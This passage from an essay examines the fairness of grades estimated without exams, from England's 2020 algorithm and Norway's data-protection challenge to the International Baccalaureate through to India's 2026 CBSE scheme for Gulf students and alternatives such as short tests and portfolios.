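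Comparisons between years also assume that the groups stay the same. Qualifications Wales' *Equalities analysis of general qualifications* warns that noticeably more GCSE students in Wales qualified for free meals in 2021. If students whose families had just lost income joined the group, its average result could change even if teachers graded the same way.

### Later evidence from university applications

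Two more recent studies use university application records, and their findings are less reassuring than Ofqual's. Ninomiya's *Reshuffling University Access* compared students' chances of an A or A* with those of similar students before the pandemic. Within the same course in 2020, White students, girls and students whose parents had better-paid jobs gained more than others. Private schools inflated grades more than state schools with similar past results, and did so even more in 2021.

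These results don't necessarily contradict Ofqual's. Ofqual set aside changes it considered too small to matter, while Ninomiya concentrated on top grades, where Lee and colleagues had also found widening gaps. But he covers only university applicants, and he judges grades against the old relationship between GCSEs and A levels, so a teacher who correctly spotted that girls had improved would look biased.

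Teachers predicted the 2020 applicants' grades in January, before anyone knew that exams would not take place. A University of Cambridge team measured how much less final grades fell short of such predictions in 2020 than in earlier years. Its paper, *Pandemic grade inflation strengthened university prospects*, covers 941,708 applicants from 2017 to 2020 and reports that grades rose by about a third of a grade. In psychology, the rise was 0.414 of a grade at private schools and 0.253 at state schools.

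State schools with the most disadvantaged students also gained more than the average state school, probably because their students' grades had more room to rise. Students at better-off state schools therefore lost out in relative terms, though few people were worried about them. The researchers call the effect on disadvantaged students "levelling", and it helped some of them get into selective universities. But by the first standard, an extra third of a grade that a student hasn't earned is still an error, even if the student deserves help.

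### Whether unchanged gaps are fair

By Ofqual's test, the model was arguably the fairest grading method of 2020, because its grades generally stayed closest to the earlier gaps between groups. The public rejected it anyway, and the Sutton Trust's *A Level and University Access 2021* (2021) lists "the enforced maintenance of these gaps" as one cause of the outrage, along with many cases of individual unfairness.

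Keeping the gaps between groups as they were makes sense if the old exams measured every group correctly and nothing has changed since. It won't satisfy someone who thinks the old gaps were unjust. Madaio and colleagues make this argument about educational algorithms in general. They say that checking whether a system is equally accurate for each group is inadequate, because a system can pass that check and still reproduce the inequalities of the schools and societies its data came from. On this view, even a perfectly accurate forecast that a poor student will get a C contributes to those inequalities.

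Lee and colleagues answer that an unbiased assessment will show differences in attainment, "not create or eradicate them". For an exam, this seems right. A student who has had two years of bad chemistry teaching probably knows less chemistry, and a certificate that hid this would mislead universities and would not help her learn the subject. A university that wants to make allowances for her school can do so more easily if an A means the same thing for everyone.

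The answer is much weaker for a grade that depends on a school's past results. An exam measures the gap between schools after students have had the chance to close it, whereas the English model started from old results and so largely carried the old gap forward. Suppose 30% of students at a rich school and 12% at a poor one usually get an A, and this year 20% at the poor school would have got one, with GCSEs no better than before. An exam would have shown the gap shrinking from 18 points to 10. The model would have kept it at 18, denying an A to eight in every hundred students at the poor school, and a comparison with earlier years would not have revealed the error.

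## Whether a person may be graded on a prediction

Most complaints about grading without exams are about wrong grades. But the last of the five premises, that it is permissible to grade a person by an estimate, could be false even if the grades were right. Suppose an exam board had a forecast that gave 97% of students the grade their competence deserves, in every subject and for every kind of student. Nothing like this forecast exists, but it would be more dependable than any exam in Ofqual's study of marking. Anyone who still objected to putting its grades on certificates would need a reason other than wrong grades.

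There are at least four such objections. Each combines a claim about grades with a claim about forecasts:

| Objection | Claim about grades | Claim about forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| The forecast ignores learning | A grade should depend on what the student knows | The forecast would be the same if the student had learned more, or less |
| It relies on other people | A grade should rest on facts about the student | The forecast rests partly on what other students did |
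| Nobody earned it | Students deserve grades for work | A forecast is not work |
| Nobody can disprove it | Students should have a chance to show what they can do | The forecast becomes final without one |

### If the student had learned more

Philosophers have long argued about a similar problem in court. In *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986), the American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson imagined a taxi that causes an accident at night. The only evidence of whose taxi it was is that a company called Red Cab runs six in ten of the town's taxis. Most people think a court shouldn't make Red Cab pay on that basis, although a civil claim normally needs only a better than even chance of being true. Thomson explained this by arguing that the evidence should have a suitable causal connection to what happened. A witness would say the taxi was red because they saw a red taxi, but Red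 Cab's share of the market has nothing to do with the accident.

This test rules out fewer forecasts than it first seems to, because a common cause can connect two things. The same ability and habits help produce both a student's GCSE grades and what they know at 18. Even a school's past results might pass on a generous reading, since the teachers who helped earlier students get As are also teaching this student.

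David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher proposed a sharper test in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (2012). Evidence is sensitive when it would probably have been different if the claim had been false. If the taxi had been green, the witness would probably have said so, but Red Cab would still have run six in ten taxis.

Suppose a student's true level in chemistry is 70, in the middle of a B. An A needs 75, and luck typically shifts a mark by 6. What would have changed if the student had learned another 10 marks' worth?

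- In an exam, the chance of an A would have been 80% instead of 20%.
- In a January mock, the chance would have risen by the same amount, but only if the extra learning came before January. A mock is a sensitive test of what a student knew in January, and the trouble starts when a board puts June on the certificate.
- Under England's 2020 model, extra learning could help only if the teacher noticed it and moved the student up the ranking, at a classmate's expense. Amara, who was already first, could have learned another year's worth of chemistry for nothing.

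A defender of forecasts might fairly answer that someone who learns less in May is often less diligent, and so would have got worse GCSEs too. This is partly why forecasts that use a student's own record work. But it doesn't help a student deciding in April whether to revise, because their GCSE grades are already fixed.

It is also unclear why a university should care about sensitivity. If 97% of the grades are right, an admissions tutor can rely on them without asking what would have happened if Leila had been lazier. Enoch, Spectre and Fisher largely accept this. They doubt that courts should give up accuracy just for sensitivity, and argue that sensitivity matters mainly because of incentives. Suppose nearly everybody at a stadium has sneaked in without paying, and a court would hold any spectator liable on that fact alone. Someone at the gate then has no legal reason to buy a ticket,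 because the court will treat them the same whether or not they pay.

The incentive argument is weak against an emergency measure. When England cancelled its exams in March 2020, students lost their reason to revise for them, whatever the replacement. The argument is much stronger against forecasting grades every year. The imaginary 97% forecast would have been based on data from students who were working towards an exam. Once students knew there would be no exam, many would stop working in the spring, and the forecast would no longer be 97% accurate.

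An exam board could tell students in advance that their mock exams will count, which would give them a reason to work earlier. Telling them that their school's past results will count would not give them that reason, because they can't improve the grades of former students.

### Judging a student by other people's results

Privacy Kit's data protection newsletter *we intend to order them to redo the awarding of grades* (2020) quoted the commentator Sunder Katwala's complaint that "Ofqual has graded the ghosts of past students". Most people probably felt the same objection in August 2020. It is hard to say what judging a person as an individual means, even though it seems obvious that we should do it.

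Frederick Schauer, an American legal scholar, argued in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003) that we can't avoid judging people by generalisations, and that supposedly individual evidence depends on them too. A chemistry exam, for example, covers only part of the syllabus, so a board that awards an A is assuming, from experience with other students, that people who answer these questions well generally know the rest. Schauer thought there could be good reasons to avoid some generalisations, such as those about race, even when the statistics support them. But if he is right, we can't condemn a forecast merely because it uses other people's results.

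Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, a Danish philosopher, argues in "We Are All Different" (2011) that treating someone as an individual means using all the relevant information that is reasonably available, which can include statistics about groups. On this view, an exam board that ignored a school's past results could be treating its students less as individuals. Kelley's formula does well by this standard because it combines the student's own mark with the group's average.

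England's model does badly because, for larger classes, it ignored the grade the teacher had proposed and used each student's GCSEs only as part of a calculation for the whole class. The teacher's ranking gave some information about the individual, but it couldn't show whether the best student was slightly or enormously better than the second. Ofqual had reason to distrust teachers' grades, but unreliable evidence normally deserves less weight rather than none.

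Benjamin Eidelson, another American legal scholar, set a different condition in *Discrimination and Disrespect* (2015). He argued that treating people as individuals includes giving reasonable weight to evidence of how they have used their autonomy to shape their lives, where that evidence is available and relevant. A student's choice to work hard at chemistry for two years, or not to, is evidence of this kind. A board that sets it aside in favour of how other students performed seems to fail Eidelson's test. Using group averages for students with thin records may be partly excusable if the board has looked for such evidence and found none.

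In *Fuck the Algorithm*, a philosophical paper named after the slogan students shouted that summer, Stinson (2022) argues that the bias in such cases can come from the algorithm itself. Stinson describes an algorithm as a set of rules for a particular task, and says that rules that are harmless for one task can be unfair for another. Many AI researchers instead blame the data and regard the algorithm as neutral mathematics.

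In 2020, for example, school boards in the Toronto area assigned children to online classes in alphabetical order. The boards were late in hiring enough teachers, so the classes at the end of the alphabet had to wait. Children whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, started two weeks late. The boards had the children's names right, and alphabetical order would have been harmless at a conference registration desk, where everyone gets a badge.

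Stinson includes England's model among the cases where the algorithm itself was biased. This seems right, because the past results it used were real exam grades, which boards can reasonably use to check national totals. The fault came from a rule that tied each student closely to their school's record, and better data would not have removed it. Stinson also distinguishes where a bias lies from who is responsible for it, so one can accept this diagnosis without thinking that anyone at Ofqual meant to favour private schools.

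A related complaint is that the model used some students to benefit others. Mougan and Brand (2023), in *Kantian Deontology Meets AI Alignment*, criticise common measures of algorithmic fairness for adding up gains and losses across people. They draw on Kant's principle of never treating a person merely as a means, and on the philosopher Christine Korsgaard's argument that something good for me and something good for you may add up to something good for nobody.

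This is a good reason not to treat errors that cancel out across a group as harmless. But it doesn't rule out forecasts, because exams also grade some students too high and others too low, and students themselves benefit from certificates that universities trust.

The complaint about other people's results is much weaker if the forecast is accurate. If Amara deserves an A* and gets one, it would be a little strange for her to object that the board used the wrong people's results to work it out. Much of the anger in 2020 presumably came from a well-founded suspicion that her school's record would produce the wrong grade.

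### Whether students have to earn a grade

If grades are like medals, a forecast can't justify a grade. When a race is cancelled, nobody gives the medal to the favourite. Even if she had a 97% chance of winning, she hasn't won, and the other runners would rightly object to her getting it.

But grades may be more like measurements. Joel Feinberg, in *Justice and Personal Desert* (1963), included grades among the things people can deserve, and thought that a person deserves a grade by having the quality being graded. A gifted student who barely studies but writes an excellent chemistry paper deserves an A, while one who works every evening and understands little doesn't, however much we admire the effort. On this view, work matters because it usually produces competence, and an accurate estimate of competence gives students what they deserve.

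This reply works only if the grade is meant to show current competence. Leila's A under England's 2020 rules would have included credit for revision she never did. She might answer that she was willing to do it and the government stopped her. That is a reason to treat her kindly, and perhaps for a university to lower its offer, but not to certify that she knows the chemistry.

The objection to grading a person on a prediction has little force against grades based on the student's own work. England's teacher-assessed grades of 2021 and the CBSE's best-of-three rule both used such work, although the Gulf students did theirs without knowing what it was for. The objection applies most clearly when the board calculates a student's grade from their school's past results. Even then, employers mostly want to know what a certificate holder can do, and would probably accept an accurate estimate if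 they had no other evidence.

### The chance to prove the forecast wrong

Students who get a disappointing exam mark have at least had the chance to do better. If their grade is predicted instead, they can check whether the board used the right numbers, but the prediction can be wrong even when the numbers are correct. Privacy Kit quoted the Higher Education Policy Institute, a British think tank, which argued that fairness to individuals required letting them appeal on the basis of their own achievements instead of their school's record.

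If a forecast is very accurate, letting students sit an exam and keep the better grade might introduce more mistakes than it corrects. Suppose 1,000 students are forecast a B, of whom 970 deserve a B, 15 deserve an A and 15 deserve a C. The board lets them all sit an exam and keep the better grade. The exam gives the right grade 80% of the time, one grade too high 10% of the time and one grade too low 10% of the time. About 14 of the students who deserve an A will get at least an A, but so will 97 of those who deserve a B. Only about one in eight of the higher grades would be deserved.

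More of the higher grades will be deserved if students have some idea of their own ability. If everyone who deserves an A sits the exam but only a tenth of the others do, more than half of the higher grades will be deserved. A small fee might discourage the others, though it would also put off poorer students. Making students keep the new mark, as the CBSE did, discourages those hoping for a lucky result, but it also deters cautious students who are right to think their forecast is too low.

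So the case for giving students a chance to disprove the forecast depends on more than accuracy. Part of it is that even the possibility of an exam gives students a reason to keep studying. The rest seems to be about control. Most people would accept a somewhat less accurate procedure for a decision about their future if they could affect the result, and I don't think this is irrational.

The best reply is that a forecast needn't be final. The objection mostly disappears if students can use the forecast to apply to university and those who disagree with it can sit an exam later, though the delay would still disadvantage them.

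### Norway's case against the International Baccalaureate

IB students tested some of these objections against the law in 2020. The grades they received that July depended partly on "school context", the IB's adjustment for each school's record. The Norwegian Ministry of Education and Research wrote to the IB for an explanation after hearing from many graduates and their parents. But governments had little power over an international organisation. Denmark's ministry for higher education (Uddannelses- og Forskningsministeriet) told parliament that the education ministry had no legal power over how the IB calculated its results.

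Data protection law offered another route, because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which also applies in Norway, gives people rights over information about them, including their grades. In early August, Norway's data protection authority, Datatilsynet, notified the IB that it intended to order the organization to redo the grades. Datatilsynet considered the grades inaccurate and the processing of students' data unfair.

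O'Hare and Amparbeng, in *How Norwegian students' privacy rights might protect their futures*, set out the authority's reasons:

- The grades were unfair because they did not rest on demonstrable academic performance, and the IB had adjusted them according to how other students had done.
- They were not accurate enough because school context might not reflect a student's actual ability, or how the student would have done in the exam.
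- The IB had not explained the calculation clearly enough, given how much the grades mattered.

Tobias Judin, the authority's head of international work, complained that a school's past results had confined students to "a particular segment", according to the University of Bergen's *Spring guest lectures in data protection and GDPR*.

The argument about accuracy is hard to assess. In a 2017 case about an Irish trainee accountant, Peter Nowak, the EU's Court of Justice held that exam answers are personal data, and that their accuracy depends on the purpose of collecting them. An exam is meant to show what the candidate knew at the time, so a wrong answer isn't inaccurate data. If a calculated grade has the same purpose, it is inaccurate when it misstates what the student knew. But without an exam, the authority could show only that the method was likely to produce errors, not which grades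 were wrong.

One can argue that a predicted grade is unfair even if it is accurate. According to *Fairness in Agreement With European Values* (2022), the GDPR's principle of fairness rules out processing personal data in ways that are unduly detrimental, unexpected or misleading to the people concerned. Students who enrolled on a course with exams could reasonably say they had not expected the IB to use their school's record against them.

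The IB denied breaking the law. Mishcon de Reya's *Will ICO have to investigate the International Baccalaureate algorithm?* (2020) reported that its lawyers also argued that the case belonged to Britain's data protection regulator, because the relevant work took place at the IB's Cardiff office. The case mattered well beyond Norway because, as Information Rights and Wrongs' *Ofqual and the International Baccalaureate* (2020) pointed out, the IB could hardly regrade only its Norwegian students when it had treated everyone's data the same way.

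On 17 August, about ten days after the notice, the IB stopped using school context to set grades and raised many of them. IE Today's *U-turn over International Baccalaureate results* reported that the new marks would use only coursework and predicted grades. The notice probably helped, but so many schools had asked for reviews that the IB might have made the change without it.

O'Hare and Amparbeng concluded that the IB could no longer use its model for Norwegian students. This goes too far, because the authority had only announced that it intended to make an order. Eleven days after the IB's change, Mishcon de Reya, a British law firm, wrote that it was still unclear whether the authority would be satisfied. The case did not lead to a fine that year. In its annual report, *Årsrapport for 2020*, Datatilsynet wrote that the year's 13 fines and other financial penalties concerned camera surveillance,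 information security, monitoring at work and credit checks.

Some students were unhappy with the new grades too. In December, Mishcon de Reya (2020) announced that it was representing students who wanted the IB to reconsider their cases, and complained that the revised method effectively ignored their teachers' predictions. The complaint shows how little the parties agreed on what a fair estimate would be, since the Norwegian authority had objected to the use of other students' results. It doesn't show that the new grades were worse, because the firm was arguing for its clients and predicted grades are usually too high.

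### European rules on automated grading

The GDPR also restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. Cyndecka, in *A dystopian story about COVID-19, Artificial Intelligence setting grades and the GDPR*, explains that such decisions are allowed only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Even then, the person is generally entitled to have a human intervene, to give their own view and to contest the decision.

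Whether a calculated grade counts as an automated decision depends on what people did to produce it. Ofqual maintained that its 2020 grades were not automated decisions because people were involved. Cyndecka argues that feeding teachers' predictions into a formula isn't enough, and that somebody has to review the result and be able to take other factors into account. Cyndecka's view seems better, because a teacher who ranked a student first had no say in whether that was worth an A* or an A. In 2021, by contrast, teachers decided the grades themselves.

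In 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. This makes it harder to avoid the rule by leaving the last step to somebody else. An exam board could therefore struggle to argue that universities, not the board, make the decisions that matter.

These rules allow a government to authorise predicted grades by law, as long as it protects students' rights. They mainly give students a way to challenge the result, though a human reviewer with the same limited record may not be able to grade much more accurately than the formula.

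The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes AI systems that evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk and adds requirements for them, including accuracy, documentation and human oversight. These requirements were originally due to begin on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

The Act might not cover the formulas boards have used in emergencies. Its definition of AI requires a system to infer how to produce its outputs, and is not meant to include rules that people have written out in full. A random forest trained on old grades would presumably count. The CBSE's 40/60 average for private candidates almost certainly wouldn't, and England's model could be argued either way. A board could therefore face fewer duties under the Act if it chose a cruder formula, even if it gave students worse grades.

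### The Gulf students in India's Supreme Court

In India, regular students from the Gulf challenged the best-of-three scheme itself, whereas Patel, the private candidate, had gone to court because he had no result at all. The Supreme Court agreed on 8 July 2026 to hear the Gulf students' challenge, according to Careers360's *Supreme Court to hear plea against CBSE evaluation policy* (2026). Careers360's *SC to hear next week plea filed by CBSE class 12 students* (2026) reported on 14 July that the court had put the hearing off for a week. Bar and Bench's *Supreme Court seeks CBSE response to plea seeking compartment exams* reported a separate request for access to the supplementary exams, which were due to start in India on 28 July but had no date in the Gulf.

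The Supreme Court of India closed the cases on 30 July in *Adithian Rajmohan Nair & Ors. versus The Union of India & Ors* (2026), an order that became public in August. The judges called the scheme a "policy decision" made to reduce the students' suffering in a war that nobody involved could control. They did not strike it down, but they also did not find it fair or accurate. The phrase "methodologically sound" in the order is a quotation from the board's own submission.

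The students had asked to sit the missing papers alongside the supplementary exams. The judges accepted the government's argument that this wasn't feasible for everyone, since the board counted 23,052 candidates in a similar position. The board promised a fresh exam for dissatisfied students once conditions allowed. The government's lawyer had suggested cutting the preparation time for it from 82 days to 70, and the judges left that decision to the authorities.

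The students got no ruling on whether a board may grade a person by an estimate, but they were promised a chance to prove the estimate wrong. The board later scheduled the repeat exams for late October, too late for anyone who had needed a better mark that summer. The judges wrote of helping the students compete for higher studies "next year".

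## Alternatives that collect new evidence

A repeat exam, like the one India's board promised the Gulf students, is the most thorough way to find out what students know after a cancellation, and usually the slowest. A board can also set a short test, use the other papers students have sat in the same exam, or collect samples of their work. The four differ in how much they reveal about current competence and in whom they suit:

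| Substitute | New evidence | Students who learn late | Students with few records | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short test | A little, all of it current | Can show what they know, with enough notice | Sit it like everyone else | Luck |
| Other papers in the same exam | A lot, but not on the missing topics | Mostly get credit | Need only the other papers | Students who are unusually good or bad at the missing part |
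| Portfolio of work | Depends how recent the work is | Get credit only if new work counts | May have nothing a school can vouch for | Outside help and uneven marking |
| Later exam | A full paper | Get credit if they still remember it | Sit it like everyone else | Results come too late |

### A test worth 20 marks

In November 2020, when another summer of disruption looked likely in England, Gill published a study of how much testing it takes to produce a reasonably reliable grade. The study used answers from about 17,000 students to a higher-tier (harder) GCSE maths paper from summer 2019. The exam had 30 questions worth 1 to 6 marks each, for a total of 100 marks.

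Gill removed the questions one at a time, at random, and added up each student's marks again after every removal. Each time, Gill also moved the grade boundaries so that the share of students at each grade stayed as close as possible to the share in the full GCSE. The last step was to compare the grades from the shortened paper with the students' real grades in the subject:

| Marks left in the paper | Exactly right | Within one grade | Exactly right after re-sorting |
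|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 69.7% | 99.3% | 86.7% |
| 50 | 54.7% | 96.3% | 80.8% |
| 20 | 40.7% | 87.2% | 74.6% |
| 10 | 25.4% | 61.8% | 48.1% |

In Ofqual's trial, its 2020 model got 73.5% of GCSE maths grades exactly right. Questions worth just 19 marks did as well by the same measure (the last column of the table). For a computer science A-level paper, questions worth 20 of the 140 marks got 57.1% of grades right after re-sorting, compared with 49.2% for the model.

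Ofqual's trial had assumed that teachers ranked their students perfectly. To make the comparison fair, Gill gave the short test the same advantage by reassigning each school's test grades to its students in the order of their real results.

Suppose four students at a school really got a 7, a 6, a 6 and a 5, but the short test gave them a 6, a 7, a 5 and a 6. Every student's grade is wrong, but the set of grades is the same, so all four count as correct after re-sorting.

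A 20-mark test is enough to estimate how many of each grade a school should get, but not to decide which students should get them. Without re-sorting, the test gave the right grade to only 41% of students. Teachers' GCSE forecasts in 2014, which Gill cites, did about as well, with 43.6% exactly right and 87.3% within one grade, though the comparison is rough because those forecasts covered all subjects. A complete paper did better, with 51.6% right on average across GCSE components after Gill adjusted the boundaries.

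### What a short test could fix

The result for schools is still valuable because it could help replace the weakest part of England's model. A board could use a short test, instead of a school's past results, to decide how many good grades a class should get, and then use the teacher's ranking to assign them.

Suppose luck typically shifts a student's mark by 6 in a full exam. In a test a quarter as long, it would shift the mark by about 12, because good and bad luck have fewer questions over which to cancel out. That is more than a whole grade for one student, but the average of a class of 25 would typically be off by only 12 / √25, or 2.4 marks. If an excellent new teacher had taught Amara's class a grade's worth more chemistry, the test would very probably detect the improvement, whereas none of the model's inputs would have changed.

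A short test is less useful than a full exam for telling Ben, who learned a lot just before the exam, from Chloe, who didn't. If one in five students with their mock marks is like Ben, a student who scores 68 in a full exam has an 85% chance of being like him, compared with only 35% for a student who scores 68 on the quarter-length test.

*How long should a high stakes test be?* explains that a short, unreliable test favours weaker students, who have a better chance of doing well by luck, while a longer test gives the strongest students the best chance to show their skills. Suppose an A requires a score of 75. A student with a true level of 80 has an 80% chance of getting an A in the full exam and a 66% chance in the short test. For a student with a true level of 60, the chance rises from under 1% in the full exam to about 11% in the short test.

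Gill's figures also come from favourable conditions. The students had covered the whole course and revised for a real exam, and they answered the 20 marks' worth of questions in the same sitting as the other 80. Those marks also counted towards the grade they were used to predict, though only as a small part of it. Gill set the boundaries using the real national results, which a board would have to forecast. But an examiner who chose the questions carefully could cover the syllabus better than a random selection does.

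Maths is probably one of the easiest subjects to test with fewer papers, because students who can do one topic can usually do others. Cambridge Assessment's *Would you get the same grade in a subject* examines the effect of having students sit fewer parts of a GCSE. It predicts larger changes of grade in drama, music and physical education, where each part tests something different. If higher-tier students of one combined science course sat three papers instead of six, fewer than half would keep the same grade. However, an exact match is harder to get in combined science because it has a finer scale of double grades, such as 8-7.

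For a private candidate, even a mark from a rough test could be much better than none. A board could also set four short tests on different days, which would bring the effect of luck back down to about 6 marks and protect a student who was ill for one of them. Each would take about 20 minutes at a mark a minute, so a school could test students in small groups. But if one five-mark question leaked, a quarter of that day's test would be worthless, and a war or a lockdown could still make it unsafe to bring students in.

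### Estimating a missed paper from the others

Mauritius already had much more evidence than a short test could provide, because candidates missed only the papers due on 13 October 2026. Le Mauricien reported that the postponement affected 12,660 School Certificate candidates and 7,890 Higher School Certificate candidates.

Cambridge's method gives a candidate the same position on the missing paper as on the others, which is slightly less accurate than the best possible forecast. If marks on two papers have a correlation of 0.8, as in Priya's example, a student who got 84 on one paper will on average get about 79 on the other, but Cambridge's method would give the student 84.

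The loss of accuracy is small. Cambridge's estimate would typically be off by 9.5 marks, compared with 9 for the best forecast. In return, the estimated marks are as spread out as real ones, so the strongest candidates at a school closed by a riot aren't pulled towards the average. If the paper counts for a third of the subject, an error of 9.5 marks changes the overall result by only about 3 marks.

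The method is also fair to most late learners. Ben's revision would show up in his other papers, and anyone with papers still to sit in the subject could raise the estimated mark by studying for them. Private candidates could be graded without a school record because the method uses only their other papers.

The father who worried about mechanics had identified the method's main weakness. Suppose his child is better than 70% of candidates at the rest of mathematics but better than 95% at mechanics. On the same scale, the board would award 68 for the missing paper, when the child would have got about 85. The child would lose almost 6 marks overall, more than half a grade. Candidates who are bad at mechanics would gain in the same way. Cambridge could reduce such errors by giving more weight to whichever of the other papers best predicts the missing one, but no weighting can account for a talent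 that only the missing paper would have tested.

According to Le Mauricien, parents asked for their children to be given 100% on the missing papers. This would guarantee that their children lost no marks, but it would help weak candidates far more than strong ones. If the missing paper were worth a third of the subject, a student averaging 40% on the other papers would gain 20 marks and a student averaging 85% would gain 5. The gap between them would shrink from 45 marks to 30 even though neither had learned anything more.

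Most of the Gulf students couldn't have used Cambridge's method. India's board sets a single written paper in each subject, so a student who missed economics had no other economics paper.

### Portfolios in the Gulf

In 2026, the British boards asked Gulf schools for portfolios of students' work instead of exams. The International Baccalaureate had its own examiners mark the coursework it used, so that part of the grade did not depend on how leniently or strictly a school marked.

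A portfolio provides new evidence only if the board accepts work done after the exams were cancelled. Otherwise, like a mock exam, it misses what students learned later, and Ben gets no credit for his revision. Husain (2026), in *UAE A-level high achievers reveal how they secured top grades*, describes students who adapted to the cancellation and built strong portfolios. But these were high achievers, and a student with no quiet place to work during a war would have found it much harder.

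Research on ordinary coursework is more encouraging than coursework's reputation suggests, though the findings are not all consistent. In GCSE subjects with both coursework and exams, Gill found that a coursework grade matched the overall grade for 38.6% of students, compared with 42.5% for an exam paper. At A level, the figures were 44.3% and 49.1%. Coursework usually counted for less of the overall grade, so its grades were bound to match less often. In design and technology, where coursework made up half of the qualification, its grades matched the overall grade more often than those from the exam papers.

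*Evidence for the reliability of coursework* compares how well coursework and exams predict students' results in later exams. In history and English literature, coursework often predicted those results just as well. This suggests that coursework measures something real, although a student who gets help with coursework at 16 may well get the same help when preparing for exams at 18.

An emergency portfolio is harder to judge than coursework, because schools may have set quite different tasks and have some choice about which pieces to send. Suppose a board asks for three pieces of work, and luck typically shifts the mark for each by 6. A school that has set eight pieces and sends the best three will overstate a student's true level by about 5.5 marks on average, while a school that has set only four will overstate it by about 2. Students at the second school therefore end up 3 or 4 marks behind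 equally able students at the first, because their teachers set them fewer pieces.

A board can limit this by specifying the tasks and having its own examiners mark them. If it relies on teachers' marks and checks only a sample, it may adjust all of a school's marks at once. With grades ten marks wide, taking four marks off everyone would lower the grades of roughly four in ten students. If the board had misjudged the school, all those errors would fall on the same year group.

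That could explain why heads in the Gulf told Tes that the grades of entire cohorts made no sense to them. Ordinary marking errors would usually scatter across a school, giving some students higher grades than expected. But grades would also be low throughout a cohort if the school had been too generous and the board had corrected it properly. The jump in top grades at Jebel Ali School is equally hard to interpret. A second group of examiners could settle either case by marking the same work without knowing which school it came from.

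Portfolios disadvantage students with few records. A student who arrived in January has little work to submit, and a private candidate may have plenty of work that no teacher saw them do. A supervised task would help both, but it would in effect be a short test set by the board.

### India's October exams

The Indian board announced its special exams on 15 September. Saseendran reported that they covered 20 academic and 20 skill-based subjects, and that students could choose which to take. Registration ran from 22 to 26 September. Students who had been absent from the original exams could not enter.

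For a retaker such as Patel, the October exam was the only one of the board's remedies that could measure what he had learned since his last attempt. It also gave late learners a full-length paper. But it came seven months after the cancelled March exams, and students who had crammed for those would have had to relearn much of the material.

By then, many students had other things to do. In *Indian expat students, parents call CBSE's Class 12 re-exam offer 'too late'* (Saseendran), a student already at university said that she and her classmates had given away their books. Vasundharadevi reported that the board held the exams at one centre in each country. Students who had left for university might therefore have had to fly back.

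Few students seem to have entered. The board drew up the timetable after registration closed, and Vasundharadevi's account of it lists only 16 of the 40 subjects. If the list is complete, probably nobody had signed up for the other 24, which include history.

Students also had to decide whether to risk the marks they had. In their petition to the Supreme Court they had asked to keep the better of the two marks, but under the board's rule the new mark was final. Suppose a student has an assessed mark of 70, and luck typically shifts an exam mark by 6:

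| True level | Average final mark, better of two | Average final mark, new mark final | Chance that the new mark is below 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 70.5 | 64 | 84% |
| 70 | 72.4 | 70 | 50% |
| 76 | 76.5 | 76 | 16% |

The better-of-two rule works well for the student in the bottom row, whose assessed mark was 6 too low. Under the board's rule, this student is right to want an exam but still has about a one in six chance of finishing below 70. A student whose university place depends on the 70 might sensibly skip the exam.

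For the student with a true level of 64, the board's rule is better only if the student enters the exam, which would correct a mark that was too high. A student who suspects the mark is too high won't enter, and keeps the 70. In practice, the rule mostly discourages students whose marks were about right from entering in the hope of a lucky result.

One compromise would let the new mark lower the old one by only a few marks at most. Students could still gain from luck, but the student in the bottom row would risk much less.

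### What the October results could show

Jagran Josh reported the release of the results but gave no figures for entries or marks. Those figures would be interesting because the Gulf is one of the few places where students have both an assessed mark and an exam mark in the same subject.

But even a large average gain would be poor evidence that the scheme had marked students too low overall. Suppose the assessed marks were right on average, with errors that followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8 marks. If only students whose marks were at least 5 too low entered, and they had forgotten nothing since March, they would gain about 10 marks on average. Refresher classes, which one group of schools in the UAE offered, could increase the gain, and seven months of forgetting could reduce it.

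Pramad Mahajan, the head teacher of Sharjah Indian School, gave better evidence that the marks were too low. He told Saseendran that schools can be relatively strict in internal tests, to encourage students to do their best in the final exam, and that some students don't take those tests seriously enough. Both would lower the marks that the board used, and a head has little reason to make up the part about strict marking. His account doesn't show how many marks students lost, or whether some schools were much stricter than others. Comparing the pre-boards with the February papers could show this far better than the October results can.

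The repeat exam would have been much more useful in June or July. This may not have been possible during a war, but the board could at least have told students in March what sort of exam would follow and which mark would count. Students could then have kept their books, and universities could have decided whether to hold places for them.

### Collecting evidence before an emergency

Boards can avoid some of this delay if schools collect good evidence every year. After the pandemic, Ofqual advised schools in England to run assessments such as mocks under exam-like conditions, keep students' work from them, and tell students beforehand that the results might count if exams were cancelled.

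The warning matters most because it largely answers the Gulf students' complaint about their pre-boards. Keeping the papers also lets a board have its own examiners re-mark them, so a school's generous or strict marking need not affect the grade on the certificate. Private candidates could benefit too, if a centre agreed to let them sit the mock.

Ofqual's advice helps late learners less, because a mock in January comes too early to reflect their revision. A warning will not make everyone revise, either. If students think exams have a 2% chance of being cancelled, most will still treat the mock as practice. Schools could hold a second mock in April, but it would take up lessons that students need for the exam they will almost certainly sit.

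Papers that count toward the grade every year don't have this problem, because students already have a reason to work for them. OxfordAQA could use results from papers that students had taken before the war. If students took a third of each A level at the end of the first year, a board would always have marks from outside examiners, on a paper students had revised for, in the right subject. Those marks would be a year old by the following summer, so the board would also need a short test to find out who had improved since. And every student would sit an extra round of exams at 17, including the great majority whose final exams go ahead as planned.
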